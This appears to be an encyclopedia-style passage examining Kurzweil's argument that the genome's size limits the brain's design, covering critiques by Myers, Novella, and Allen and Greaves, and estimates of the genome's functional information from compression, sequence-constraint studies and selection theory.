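Ganapati reported Kurzweil as saying that even a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until someone trained it. The million lines therefore correspond to Turing's child machine, not to an educated adult. Kurzweil expected training to be less of a burden for machines than for people, because machines can copy what they have learned. One of his companies had spent years training a single computer to recognise speech, using thousands of hours of recordings, and any other computer could then load the result in seconds.

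### Dates for hardware and software

Kurzweil based his dates on trends in computing and brain scanning, because a limit on the length of a design does not show how long people will take to find it. In 2005 he wrote that the resolution of noninvasive scanners was doubling about every twelve months.

Kurzweil gave hardware and software separate dates. In the 2001 reply he predicted that $1,000 would buy enough computing power to match the brain by 2020, and that the software would take until around 2030. In 2002 he thought it conservative to expect a model of how the brain works within 25 years, or by about 2027. *The Singularity Is Near* moved the hardware date to around 2023. That date is based on 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for reproducing what each brain region does. Simulating the details of every neuron and connection would take about a thousand times more.

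Ganapati's report of the 2010 talk gave a much earlier date for the software side. Ganapati wrote that reverse-engineering the brain might be only a decade away, and the headline named 2020. Kurzweil later disputed this. He returned to his forecasts in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he uses recent technical advances to argue that people will transform life on Earth for the better.

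## The critics of 2010 and 2011 and Kurzweil's answers

PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, read Ganapati's report of the Singularity Summit talk and attacked Kurzweil on his blog on 17 August 2010. Kurzweil answered on 20 August, and Myers replied the next day. Several of Myers's points are objections to building a brain by decoding the genome, which Kurzweil did not plan to do. But Myers also denied that the size of a genome limits the complexity of the brain that grows from it, and if he was right about that, Kurzweil's argument fails.

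### Data and program

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers quoted the report's sentence "The design of the brain is in the genome" and called it "utterly false". In his account, the genome holds a set of molecular tools and conditional logic that lets cells respond to their surroundings. The brain forms as cells interact, and biologists understand only a small part of how they do so. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," Myers wrote, and the program is the development of the organism. He concluded that Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development to get a simulated brain, and that working out how proteins fold would be an essential first step.

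Kurzweil had not proposed to do this. Ganapati quoted him as saying that "the real objective is to understand the principle of operation of the brain", not necessarily to build a grand simulation. Myers mentioned neither that remark nor Kurzweil's statement that a simulated brain would still need training. But the misreading was easy to make, because Ganapati presented the calculation as the reason a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a brain, and did not explain that Kurzweil meant it only as an estimate of complexity.

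If the genome is data for a program called development, a full description of the newborn brain must include both the genome and that program. How much the program adds to the length of the description depends on where it comes from. Myers described development as the product of interactions between the regulatory parts of the genome and the environment. The regulatory parts are already included in the 775 megabytes, so only what the egg cell and the environment contribute would add to the total.

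### Twelve bytes for a protein

Myers chose two proteins from a database to show how hard it is to tell what a protein does from its sequence. One of them, RHEB, is a chain of 184 amino acids. It switches on a group of proteins called mTORC1, which matches a cell's protein production to its supply of nutrients, and it inhibits another signalling pathway. In these ways it helps to control how fast cells multiply. Researchers discovered this by altering one protein and measuring the effects on others.

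His second example, FABP7, has 132 amino acids. Radial glia, cells that produce neurons and guide them to their places in the growing brain, make this protein. In mice, they make it only if another protein can attach to a particular site beside its gene. Mice that lack both the Notch1 and Notch3 receptors make less FABP7 in the forebrain.

Myers wrote that Kurzweil "pretends" to reduce RHEB to about 12 bytes and would compress FABP7 to 8 bytes. Kurzweil had given no figure for any single protein. Myers did not show his working, but both numbers can be reproduced by counting one byte per amino acid and dividing by 16, the ratio by which Kurzweil had compressed the whole genome in his talk.

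The average saving for the whole genome does not apply to a gene that occurs only once, because the savings come from repeats such as Alu, as Kurzweil noted on Edge in 2001. The table compares Myers's figures with the size of each sequence, first as DNA and then as a list of amino acids. Specifying one of twenty amino acids takes log2(20), or about 4.3 bits.

| Protein | Amino acids | As DNA, 2 bits per base pair | As amino acids, 4.3 bits each | Myers's figure |
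|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHEB | 184 | 138 bytes | 99 bytes | 12 bytes |
| FABP7 | 132 | 99 bytes | 71 bytes | 8 bytes |

At the rate of Kurzweil's own gene-by-gene estimate from 2005, RHEB takes up about 85 bytes, seven times what Myers attributed to him.

Correcting the byte count does not answer Myers's main point, which was that a protein achieves nothing alone. A table recording which of the 20,000 human proteins act on which others, with one yes-or-no entry for each pair, would need 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes, which happens to be Kurzweil's figure for the entire design of the brain. But this table does not have to be added to the length of the genome, because a cell works without one. Whether two proteins fit together depends on their shapes and electrical charges, which follow from their sequences and the laws of physics, given the conditions inside a cell. A biologist who can't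 calculate the entries has to measure them, and that could take many decades. The RHEB example is therefore good evidence that the brain's chemistry will be hard to understand, but not that the design is any longer.

In a note he added to the post, Myers said he did not expect a brain simulator to imitate every protein, but he thought engineers would still need to understand how the molecules work. He had no objection in principle to building an artificial brain. He and Kurzweil still disagreed about how much of the chemistry engineers can ignore, and Kurzweil expected to ignore most of it.

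### The exchange of 20 and 21 August

Kurzweil first corrected the date. He had said that people would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one. He said he had mentioned the genome to rebut the idea that a system comparable to the brain would take trillions of lines of code. It was one of several arguments against that idea, not a proposed method. He restated that "the information in the genome constrains the amount of information in the brain" before the brain interacts with its environment, a qualification that Ganapati's article had left out.

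Myers, in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, replied that he did not care about the date and had never made an issue of it, although the note on his first post called Kurzweil's timeline absurd. His better complaint was that Kurzweil had no measure of how much people already know about the brain, how much they need to know, or how quickly they are learning it. Without those quantities, nobody can turn exponential growth into a date. Myers pointed out that a penny in the bank also grows exponentially but will not become a million dollars in twenty years. This is a serious objection to Kurzweil's forecast of around 2030, but the genome argument does not depend on any date.

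Myers also complained that Kurzweil had not explained how anyone would reverse-engineer the brain. Kurzweil's books had described at length a method of scanning the brain and modeling it region by region. Myers expected the work to be "a long hard slog" in physiology, molecular biology, genetics and development.

### When a seed limits what grows from it

In the most important passage of his second post, Myers considered a process that starts from what he called a seed of information and gains more information from many later activities and interactions. He argued that measuring the seed cannot give an upper limit on the complexity of such a process. This is true only of some processes, depending on where the additional information comes from.

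The Game of Life, invented by the British mathematician John Conway, is a process with no outside input. It runs on an endless grid of squares, each live or dead. At every step, a live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. All other squares are dead at the next step. One well-known starting pattern, the R-pentomino, has only five live squares. It spreads and breaks apart for 1,103 steps before settling into 116 live squares arranged in simple shapes.

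The squares interact at every step, and nobody could guess the outcome from the starting squares. But the rules, the five starting squares and the number 1,103 describe the outcome completely, and writing that number takes only 11 bits. In a closed process like this one, interactions make the result harder to predict but don't make its description longer.

Now suppose someone tosses a coin at each step and changes the state of one particular square whenever it lands heads. The outcome then also depends on the tosses, so a description may need up to 1,103 more bits to record them. If a camera pointed at a street replaced the coin, the extra bits would carry information about the street.

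The limit for a brain has the same form:

K(brain) ≤ |genome| + |rules of development| + |outside input| + c

Here K(brain) is the description length of the brain, vertical bars give lengths in bits, and c is a small constant for joining the parts. The rules of development include the chemistry by which cells read DNA. Outside input includes signals from the world and chance events, such as which of two growing nerve fibres arrives first.

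Most of what Myers emphasised, such as proteins acting on proteins and cells signalling to cells, happens inside the process and adds nothing to the right-hand side beyond the rules. He was right that outside input can add a great deal, so the genome alone does not limit how much information an adult brain can contain. But this was no objection to Kurzweil's claim about the design, and Kurzweil himself had said since 2001 that most of the information in an adult brain comes from random wiring and learning.

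Details settled by chance are also not part of the design. If a neuron works equally well with any of a thousand arrangements of branches, the design needs only an instruction to pick one of them.

### The processor comparison

Myers illustrated his point with an Intel processor. He argued that it would be absurd to count its transistors and conclude from the small number that it takes little information to create every operating system, every computer game and Microsoft Word. A programmer who wrote a perfect imitation of the processor would still not have the game *Halo: Reach*. The human operating system isn't available ready-made either, so someone would have to work out that software too.

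He was right about processors. A processor can run nearly any program, and programmers supply the programs from outside, so its design doesn't limit their length. Much of what an adult knows, such as French or chess, also comes from outside, and the size of the genome doesn't limit how much of it there is to learn. Kurzweil agreed, which is why he expected to have to train his simulated brain.

The comparison would refute the limit on inborn design only if something outside the genome gave a newborn its ability to learn, as programmers give a computer its software. Myers pointed to development. But the part of development that happens among the embryo's own cells works from the genome, with no equivalent of a programmer. A closer comparison would be a computer with a small built-in program that unpacks a much larger one when the machine is first switched on. The length of the small program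 limits the description length of the large one, however big the large one is after unpacking.

### Novella on the brain and its environment

The American neurologist Steven Novella responded on 23 August in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He accepted that Kurzweil had never planned to read the brain's design out of the genome, and he thought Myers had been too harsh. On forecasting, he placed himself between the two. He noted that the Human Genome Project had finished ahead of schedule, but that decoding the last tenth of the genome was no harder than decoding the first. He expected the study of the brain to be more like speech recognition, where each gain in accuracy had been harder to achieve than the one before. Speech recognition began to improve rapidly again within a few years, after researchers turned to large neural networks.

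Novella sided with Myers on the brain's complexity and gave a better reason. Kurzweil had limited his claim to the brain before it interacts with its environment, and Novella argued that no such brain exists. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, depth perception requires the use of both eyes, the motor system has to work against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language. On this account, outside input shapes the brain's basic layout as well as its memories, and much of that input comes from the body.

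This is a fair objection to Kurzweil's wording of the limit, but the limit can be stated without mentioning a time before interaction begins. The formula above has a term for outside input, and Novella's examples raise the question of how large that term is. A system can need an input and still get little information from it. A program that waits for any key to be pressed cannot continue until that happens, yet it receives almost no information from the key press. If nearly any ordinary surroundings let the visual cortex develop normally, the particular room a baby lies in adds little information to the design.

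A baby may get more information from what all ordinary surroundings have in common, such as edges and objects that keep their shape as they move. A machine with a camera would get this information too, so its programmers would not have to supply it. Kurzweil's defenders in online discussions made a similar argument about language and culture. They said he wanted a machine that could learn from people as a child does, so what it learned should not count towards the size of its design.

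Under that defence, the genome's size measures only the design of a learner that has suitable senses, something like a body, and years of suitable experience. Programmers who want to do without any of these will have to provide a substitute, and the genome's size can't be used to estimate how large that substitute would be.

### Differences between the modules

Both critics also attacked Kurzweil's second argument, that the brain consists of a few modules repeated many times. Myers agreed that the cortex has broad arrays of similar elements. But he wrote that each pyramidal neuron is "as unique as a snowflake", and that a brain would not work if they were all identical. He added that the genome does not specify the differences between them.

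If the genome does not specify the differences, they must come from chance or outside input, and Kurzweil had allowed for both. He had described modules that vary at random within limits. The snowflake comparison is apt because no two snowflakes are alike, but physicists can explain all of them with the same rules of crystal growth, plus the temperature and humidity that each flake fell through.

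Novella replied that describing one module and then writing "repeat one billion times" is not enough, because every copy has its own meaningful pattern of connections to other parts of the brain and to the body. The pattern is fairly simple in the primary visual cortex, because a grid of neurons corresponds to the field of view. Novella thought this simplicity made the region one of the easiest to reverse-engineer and a poor guide to the rest of the brain. The regions that handle abstract thought and planning have no such map. Nobody knew how a pattern of connections represents a word, or how it links to the word's sound, spelling and meaning.

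The genome is too small to specify those patterns one by one, so general rules, chance or experience must produce them. The cortex has enough neurons for about 150 million modules of the size Kurzweil described, and picking one of the others as a partner takes 27 bits. Specifying one freely chosen partner for every module would therefore take about 500 megabytes, or two-thirds of the raw genome, and two partners each would not fit.

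Novella's example is the connections that represent a word, but these clearly come from experience, since children learn whichever language they hear. His objection is stronger for the broad wiring between brain regions, which is similar in everyone. Kurzweil asserted that this wiring also has "massive redundancy", but gave no evidence in his answer.

### From chemistry to computer code

Kurzweil's defenders online mostly thought Myers had misunderstood the argument. They said that if the genome does not limit the brain's inborn design, some other source of inherited information must exist, and Myers had not named one large enough. But some participants in the same discussions raised a difficulty that neither Myers nor Novella had mentioned.

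The lengths of a design's descriptions on two machines can differ by a constant of unknown size, and the genome runs on chemistry rather than a computer. A design that takes 25 million bytes as DNA could therefore, in principle, take far more as software. One defender answered that if a thought takes twelve seconds to express in English, a sensible first guess is that it takes about twelve seconds in Swahili. A critic replied that human languages resemble one another because their speakers have similar brains and concerns. The critic thought a better test would be to translate an English sentence into the programming language C, which might change its length enormously.

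The defender saw no reason intelligence should be easier to express in chemistry than in code. Some abilities, such as multiplying large numbers, are easy to program but rare in nature, so translating the design into code could also shorten it. This is a reasonable first guess, but it is weaker than the strict limit Kurzweil claimed.

Running time makes the difficulty worse. The laws that govern molecules are short compared with the genome, so a program containing those laws, the genome and a description of a fertilised egg might be fairly short and still grow a brain in simulation. It would stay within the formula's limit, but no computer could finish running it in a useful time, because it would have to simulate every molecule. Software that people can run must take shortcuts, and the formula does not limit the length of a program that takes them.

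Kurzweil also needs the premise that the brain's methods of processing information are simpler than its chemistry. He argued for this elsewhere, using a comparison to transistors and Watts's model of hearing. But that evidence comes from studying brains and computers, and the size of the genome does not support the premise.

### Myers's prediction about proteins

Myers ended his first post by predicting that nobody would be able to enter the sequence of an unknown protein into a computer by 2020 and get "a complete description of all of its functions". He also guaranteed that experimenters would not have produced a complete account of every protein involved in brain development and function by then.

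He was right, and no program can do this in December 2026 either. But the first step he described, predicting how a protein folds, went much better than he expected. In November 2020, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 was tested in a contest against measured structures that the organisers had withheld. For many of the proteins, its predicted shapes were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. The program had learned from roughly 170,000 structures worked out by experimenters over several decades, and also compared each new sequence with related sequences from other organisms. The final shape it predicts is often a useful clue to a protein's function, but the shape alone would not tell a biologist everything RHEB does in a living cell.

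A second family of DeepMind programs deals with the regulatory part of the genome. *AlphaGenome Atlas* (Kohli and Avsec, 2026) introduced a database of the predicted effects of every possible change to a single base pair in human DNA. With three alternatives at each of 3.1 billion positions, it covers about nine billion changes.

The newest of these programs, AlphaGenome 2, appeared in November 2026. It takes a stretch of one million base pairs and predicts how active the genes there will be, as Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues explain in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*. The researchers tested how well it identifies the DNA differences that make genes more or less active in particular kinds of cell. When they set it so that 90 percent of its picks were correct, it found twice as many of these differences as earlier models.

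AlphaGenome 2 requires a tissue, cell type or cell state as input, as well as the DNA. Gayoso and colleagues can infer this from measurements of which genes the cell is using, but the program does not infer it from the sequence. This supports Myers's statement that what a stretch of DNA does depends on the state of the cell. But it is not evidence of a large store of design outside the genome, because each cell's state in an embryo results from earlier steps in a process that began with one cell. To predict the states from the beginning, a program would have to follow development from the egg onwards, which AlphaGenome 2 does not do.

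The successes and gaps of these programs have little bearing on how long the brain's design is. AlphaFold increased how much people could work out from a sequence, which affects how quickly they can understand the brain, but it left the number of base pairs in the human genome unchanged.

### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. They accepted that machines might one day surpass people, but thought this would happen far later than Kurzweil's date of about 2045. They restated the software objection, arguing that the necessary software requires a scientific understanding of human thought that nobody has.

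AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument of Allen and Greaves, who considered three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it from scans, and creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045. Brain science advances irregularly, and nobody can predict when discoveries will come. Scans are not enough without knowledge of how the parts behave, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate flight. And research on artificial intelligence did not seem to them to be speeding up exponentially.

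Allen and Greaves saw a pattern in the study of natural systems that they called the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes the passage about the brain. Allen and Greaves wrote that a computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, but evolution and environmental factors have individually refined every structure and neural circuit in the brain. The closer researchers look, the more variation they find. Kling thought the same was true of cancer and macroeconomics.

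In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, even though the title of Allen's essay played on the book's. He then repeated the genome argument in a passage that the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces. He called it "simply impossible" for every structure and circuit to be unique, because the design would then be far too large for the genome. This time he addressed the environment in advance, writing that experience and learning add a significant amount of information, "but the same can be said of AI systems".

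That reply rebuts only half of what Allen and Greaves wrote. Evolution can refine a circuit only through what parents pass on. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes are 200 million bits, little more than one bit for each of 150 million cortical modules. Even the whole raw genome would provide about 41 bits per module, with nothing left for the rest of the body. Evolution therefore cannot have adjusted every small circuit separately. But Allen and Greaves also named environmental factors, and the genome's size does not prevent experience from making every circuit different.

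Evolution could also have refined larger structures one by one. If the brain has 500 regions, 25 million bytes allow 50,000 bytes for each, enough for a long list of individual adjustments. If researchers had to discover 500 such lists, they would be right to speak of a complexity brake, even though Kurzweil's figures would still be correct.

Kurzweil estimated how much there is to discover about the brain's design, while Allen and Greaves were concerned with how quickly people can discover it. If the amount is limited, progress in understanding the design cannot keep slowing forever, but it could still be slow for a century. AI Impacts concluded that Allen and Greaves had not adequately supported their claims about speed either. Judging whether progress is too slow to reach a goal by a certain date requires measures of its rate and of how much work remains, which Myers had asked Kurzweil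 for a year earlier. Since 2011, most progress in AI has come from building systems from scratch and training them on data, without a detailed understanding of the brain.

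## How many bytes of the genome carry design

Kurzweil's critics argued about what a figure of 25 million bytes would prove, and mostly did not dispute the figure itself. Since then, researchers have compressed complete human genomes and estimated how much of the sequence natural selection preserves. Others have tried to calculate the maximum amount of information that selection can maintain.

### What compression programs achieve

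Sousa, Pinho and Pratas (2024), in *JARVIS3*, compressed the complete human genome to about 539 megabytes with a program written for DNA. That is about 1.4 bits per base pair, 30 percent less than the 2 bits needed for plain storage. It was the smallest result in the standard benchmark at the time, but only about 4 megabytes smaller than the previous record. Silva, Pratas and Pinho (2020), in *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks*, had already reached 561 megabytes on an older version of the sequence.

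Language models have not done better. *DNA Compression with Genomic Language Models* (2026) describes small networks trained to predict DNA much as a chatbot's network predicts text. The best one needed 1.47 bits per base pair, which put it fourth in the same benchmark. That figure excludes the size of the network, which is needed to decompress the file. A network that size has roughly a hundred million weights, which would take up about 200 megabytes at two bytes each.

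Compression ratios for DNA can look higher than this because they often start from a text file, which uses a whole byte for each base pair. Szewczyk and Rahmann (2026) point out in *Hecate* that writing each base pair in two bits saves 75 percent before any real compression begins. Compression to 539 megabytes is a ratio of almost 6 to 1 when measured from the text file, but 1.4 to 1 when measured from the 775 megabytes that Kurzweil started with, compared with the 16 to 1 he needed.

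Kurzweil expected the genome to compress well because it is so repetitive. Nearly half of it comes from transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves into new places, and some families have hundreds of thousands of copies. But *Proteome diversification by genomic parasites* notes that mutation has damaged the vast majority of these copies, so few of them are still identical.

The JARVIS3 program shows what this damage costs. When the last dozen or so base pairs match an earlier stretch of the sequence, the program predicts that the next one will match too. It counts its hits (h) and misses (m) and gives the prediction a probability of

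P = (h + 1) / (h + m + 2).

The other three possibilities share the remaining probability. A base pair with probability p then takes −log2(p) bits to store, so likely base pairs take fewer bits than unlikely ones.

Suppose a copy of the 300-base-pair Alu sequence differs from an earlier copy at one position in ten. After 90 hits and 10 misses, P is 0.89. Each further hit takes 0.16 bits and each miss takes 4.8, for an average of 0.63 bits per base. The copy takes about 24 bytes instead of 75, and a million such copies take 24 megabytes. If the copies were identical, the program could store the sequence once and list a million positions, which would take about 4 megabytes. For older repeats that differ at three positions in ten, the average rises to 1.36 bits per base, and the saving falls to a third of the uncompressed size.

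Most of these differences have no known effect on the organism, so the 539 megabytes do not show that the design is large.

Claims that a human genome fits into a few megabytes refer only to its differences from a standard human sequence. *Genome Compression Against a Reference* (Laud, Menghani and Keralapura, 2020) describes a tool that stores one person's genome in about 4 megabytes by recording only those differences. Szewczyk and Rahmann cite an estimate that a typical person differs from the standard at about 20 million base pairs, or 0.6 percent. Anyone reconstructing the genome from this list must already have the other 99.4 percent. The list's length shows how much people differ from one another, but most of what makes a human brain is in the part they share.

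### How much of the sequence matters

In 2012 the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE), a large project to catalogue the working parts of the genome, announced that it could assign a "biochemical function" to 80 percent of human DNA. That would be 620 megabytes, about ten times the amount Kurzweil allows in his argument.

ENCODE counted a stretch of DNA as functional if at least one of the project's laboratory tests detected activity there, such as a cell copying the stretch into RNA. Critics replied that DNA can be active without having a function. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* compares ENCODE's reasoning to watching a car hit a pedestrian and concluding that the hood's function is to injure pedestrians. Cells copy some DNA by accident, and proteins attach to many places on DNA where they do nothing useful.

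The alternative is to look for sequence that selection has protected from change. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) compared the genomes of pairs of mammals to find mutations that insert or delete base pairs. Where the sequence doesn't matter, these mutations fall more or less at random, and the distances between them follow a predictable pattern. The genomes had more long stretches without insertions or deletions than this pattern predicts, and the excess showed how much DNA selection had protected in both species.

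The estimate of how much DNA selection protects depended on how closely related the two compared species were. The protected sequence that humans share with mice makes up only 2.2 percent of the human genome, while dogs and ferrets, much closer relatives, share about twice as much. Rands and colleagues concluded that functional DNA outside the genes is gained and lost over time, with about half of it turning over in 130 million years. By extrapolating to the present, they estimated that selection now protects 8.2 percent of the human genome, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2 percent. That range equals 220 to 286 million base pairs, or 55 to 72 megabytes.

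*The extent of functionality in the human genome* (2013), which argues that a large fraction of the genome is functional, objects that such comparisons use transposable elements as their baseline for useless DNA. If many of these elements are useful, the baseline is wrong. Rands and colleagues used old transposable elements to measure how far two species had diverged, but they got similar results from positions inside genes where a mutation leaves the protein unchanged. Their estimate therefore does not depend entirely on the disputed assumption.

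A second worry is that comparing distant species misses functions that evolved recently. The extrapolation is meant to correct for this. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* provides direct evidence that such functions exist, reporting regulatory DNA that selection has protected only in primates. In data from 141,456 people, the genes that this DNA probably controls had fewer disabling mutations than expected.

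In 2023 the Zoonomia project made a larger comparison, of 240 mammal genomes. It estimated that selection protects at least 332 million base pairs of the human genome, or 83 megabytes, according to *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting 2023), a commentary by one of Rands's co-authors. That is 11.6 percent of the 2.85 billion base pairs the project examined and 10.7 percent of the complete genome. Estimates for four other species ranged from 239 to 367 million base pairs, but the method could not establish whether mammals really differ this much. The project also checked 15.6 million sites where regulatory proteins attach to DNA and found that selection had not preserved 88 percent of them. This is strong evidence against counting every site of biochemical activity as functional.

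The dispute continues, but the more recent review *Genomic indicators of gene function* describes "junk DNA" as a null hypothesis: researchers should assume a stretch is useless until they find evidence of a function. Doolittle and Brunet (2017), in *On causal roles and selected effects*, estimate that perhaps 90 percent of the genome does not help the organism in any way that depends on its sequence. Some of this DNA might still be useful, for example as a spacer, but recording a spacer's length takes only a few bytes, so even a long one would add almost nothing to the design.

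The estimates of 8 to 11 percent come to roughly 60 to 85 megabytes at two bits per base pair. The information content could be lower, because many protected positions can hold more than one of the four bases without harm. Compression would probably not reduce it much. *Protein is incompressible*, a 1999 paper that Szewczyk and Rahmann cite, found that knowing more of a protein's preceding sequence soon stops helping to predict what comes next. Even if functional DNA compressed as well as the whole genome does, 60 to 85 megabytes would shrink only to between 42 and 59.

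### How much information selection can maintain

Some biologists have tried to set a limit from theory, without examining the sequence. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura calculated how quickly selection adds information to a genome. Suppose one in 1,024 copies of a gene carries a new variant. Without selection, the variant has a 1 in 1,024 chance of eventually replacing all the others. If selection makes that replacement certain, it adds log2(1,024), or 10 bits, of information.

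For a new gene variant to replace an old one, individuals without it must leave fewer offspring. Kimura supposed that a species can tolerate losing about a fifth of its reproduction this way. His formula divides that loss by the natural logarithm of 2, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. Over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, this adds up to about 10^8 bits, or 12.5 megabytes. In 1995 R. P. Worden derived a similar speed limit, usually a small fraction of a bit per generation, for the genetic information expressed in an organism's traits.

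Theory of this general kind has had some success. According to *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology*, population geneticists estimated decades before the Human Genome Project that humans have about 30,000 genes and no more than 40,000. Their estimate was much closer to the actual number than later estimates of 100,000.

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, tried to calculate how much a genome can hold before copying errors destroy it as fast as selection repairs it. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* sets out the steps:

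1. If two parents have sixteen children and only two survive to breed, selection has kept one possibility in eight, which is 3 bits. Mammals manage about 1 bit per generation.
2. A harmful mutation spreads until it kills someone. One that kills a carrier in 10,000 will reach about 10,000 people first. On average, then, removing any harmful mutation takes one death, however mild its effect.
3. Every base pair that matters therefore uses up the same amount of selection, whether it is vital or only slightly useful.
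4. Copying errors affect about one base pair in 10^8 per generation, so 1 bit of selection can protect about 10^8 base pairs.
5. At two bits each, these hold 25 megabytes.

In a comment below the post, Yudkowsky concluded from this result that the brain's core learning algorithms must fit within the same 25 megabytes. This matches Kurzweil's figure for the brain. If the reasoning had held, it would have supported the genome argument without data on compression or function.

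The calculation failed when Yudkowsky tested it with a short program. In the program, every pair of parents had four children and the fitter half of the population survived, and the simulated genomes maintained more information than the calculation allowed. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a genome can maintain grows with the inverse square of the error rate. At a rate of 10^-8, this would allow the entire human genome to be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a note to the post advising readers not to cite the calculation.

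The mistake is in the use of step 2. Even if each mutation leads to one death on average in some circumstances, a single death can remove many mutations at once, because some individuals carry more of them than others. Sexual reproduction keeps producing individuals with more mutations by shuffling the parents' DNA.

If all 3.1 billion base pairs mattered, each child would have about 31 new errors. If the average individual carries N errors and sex distributes them at random, the number varies between individuals with a standard deviation of √N. If only the half with the fewest errors breeds, the average falls by about 0.8√N. Errors stop accumulating when 0.8√N equals 31, at about 1,500 errors per individual. A genome of 3.1 billion base pairs with so few errors would be almost intact. Real selection is much less efficient, since many deaths have nothing to do with genes, but the example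 shows that 1 bit of selection per generation does not impose a limit of 10^8 base pairs.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection in the comments. If a program changes at random and its author may correct only K bits, the finished program can still have far more than K functional bits. Yudkowsky accepted that functional DNA can outgrow the information that selection has put into it, for example when a gene is duplicated and the copy takes on a new role. But he answered that selection must still protect every functional base pair from copying errors, however it arose. This is a good reply, but it relies on his calculation of how much DNA selection can maintain, which the simulations had contradicted.

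Watkins derived the inverse-square result mathematically in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*. He imagined a geneticist in prison who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. A colleague outside catches one of the flies and reads its genome. The most information the geneticist can send this way is also the most that selection can put into a genome.

For a short genome that selection keeps nearly free of errors, Watkins found a limit of (ln 2)/u bits, where u is the error rate per position. When u is 10^-8, this is about 69 million bits, or 9 megabytes, less than Yudkowsky's figure. For a very long genome with sexual reproduction, the limit is proportional to 1/u² and comes to about 10^15 bits. Selection then gives each position only a slight bias, and the biases add up. Reaching that limit would take more than 10^14 positions and a population of over 25 million,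 so it has little direct bearing on humans. Without sexual reproduction, the limit stays close to the lower figure unless the population is impossibly large.

These results depend on how genes combine to determine fitness. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* credits the physicist David MacKay with an earlier proof that shuffling genes lets selection gain information faster. Worden objected that MacKay treated fitness as a sum of separate contributions, which is unrealistic for living things. Watkins's model scores a genome by how many positions match an ideal one, so the same objection applies to it.

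In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022), Hledík, Barton and Tkačik proved a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection changes the probabilities of different evolutionary outcomes. A position in the genome holds 2 bits if selection alone would make evolution settle on the same base there every time, and a fraction of a bit if selection only makes one base somewhat more likely.

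Under sexual reproduction, the gain per generation is at most twice the population size times the variation in fitness, also measured in bits. A population of 10,000 with one bit of variation could therefore gain at most 20,000 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could fill all 6.2 billion bits of the human genome in 310,000 generations, far fewer than mammals have had. Actual gains are probably much smaller, but the theorem does not rule out that selection filled the whole genome.

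Hledík and colleagues explain that Kimura and Worden arrived at stricter limits because their calculations left out chance. Strong selection mostly speeds up changes rather than affecting how they end. Weak selection on many positions is more efficient. In one simulation, 40 individuals had 1,000 positions under weak selection. Each position held less than a tenth of a bit, but together they held 88 bits, about fifty times as much as strong selection could have maintained with the same variation in fitness.

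They did not find a general limit on how much information natural selection can maintain, though they expect the human genome to hold far less than its maximum. The theory therefore does not support a figure of tens of megabytes. It also makes the estimates from protected sequence somewhat less certain, because comparisons between species might miss information spread thinly over many positions.

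### The brain's share

Biologists can't check Kurzweil's assumption that about half of the design concerns the brain, because most human genes are active somewhere in the brain, and most of those are active in other organs too. RHEB, the growth-controlling protein Myers chose as an example, works in cells throughout the body. The gene pax-6, which helps build the eye, also helps form the forebrain and the insulin-producing cells of the pancreas.

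Suppose the functional part of the genome takes up 60 megabytes, of which 10 affect only the brain, 20 affect only other organs, and 30 affect both. The brain uses 40 megabytes, or two-thirds of the total. But someone who already had a full description of the rest of the body would need only 10 more megabytes to add the brain, or one-sixth of the total. Either fraction could reasonably be called the brain's share, and there is no biological reason to split the shared 30 megabytes evenly.

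For software, 40 megabytes would be too high because a program doesn't need the genes that keep a cell alive. But 10 megabytes could be too low because it leaves out genes that are also used outside the brain. For example, some of the molecules that guide growing nerve fibres also guide growing blood vessels, and a programmer would have to supply an equivalent.

Regulatory DNA is easier to divide by organ, since a gene can have separate switches for different organs. However, Ponting reports that Zoonomia individually identified 101 million protected base pairs, and that half of them lie outside the protein-coding sequence and have no known function. Nobody can yet assign that half to the brain or any other organ.

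Using the whole functional fraction of the genome as an upper estimate for the brain is safer than halving it. This gives 60 to 85 megabytes, about three times Kurzweil's 25 million bytes. Measurements of protected sequence support a figure of that size, while compression gives a much larger one and the theory of selection sets no useful limit.

| What the figure measures | Amount | Megabytes |
|---|---|---|
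| Raw genome | 3.1 billion base pairs | 775 |
| Biochemical activity (ENCODE) | 80% of the genome | 620 |
| Whole genome, best lossless compression (Sousa and colleagues) | 1.4 bits per base pair | 539 |
| Sequence protected in mammals (Zoonomia, from Ponting) | 332 million base pairs | 83 |
| Sequence protected at present (Rands and colleagues) | 220–286 million base pairs | 55–72 |
| Protected base pairs identified individually (Zoonomia, from Ponting) | 101 million base pairs | 25 |
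| Most that selection can maintain (Yudkowsky, withdrawn) | 100 million base pairs | 25 |
| Information gained since the Cambrian (Kimura, limit too strict) | 10^8 bits | 12.5 |
| One person's differences from a reference (Laud and colleagues) | about 0.6% of the genome | 4 |
| Brain's share of the functional part | no agreed definition | at most about 60–85 |

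## What the cell, development and the environment add

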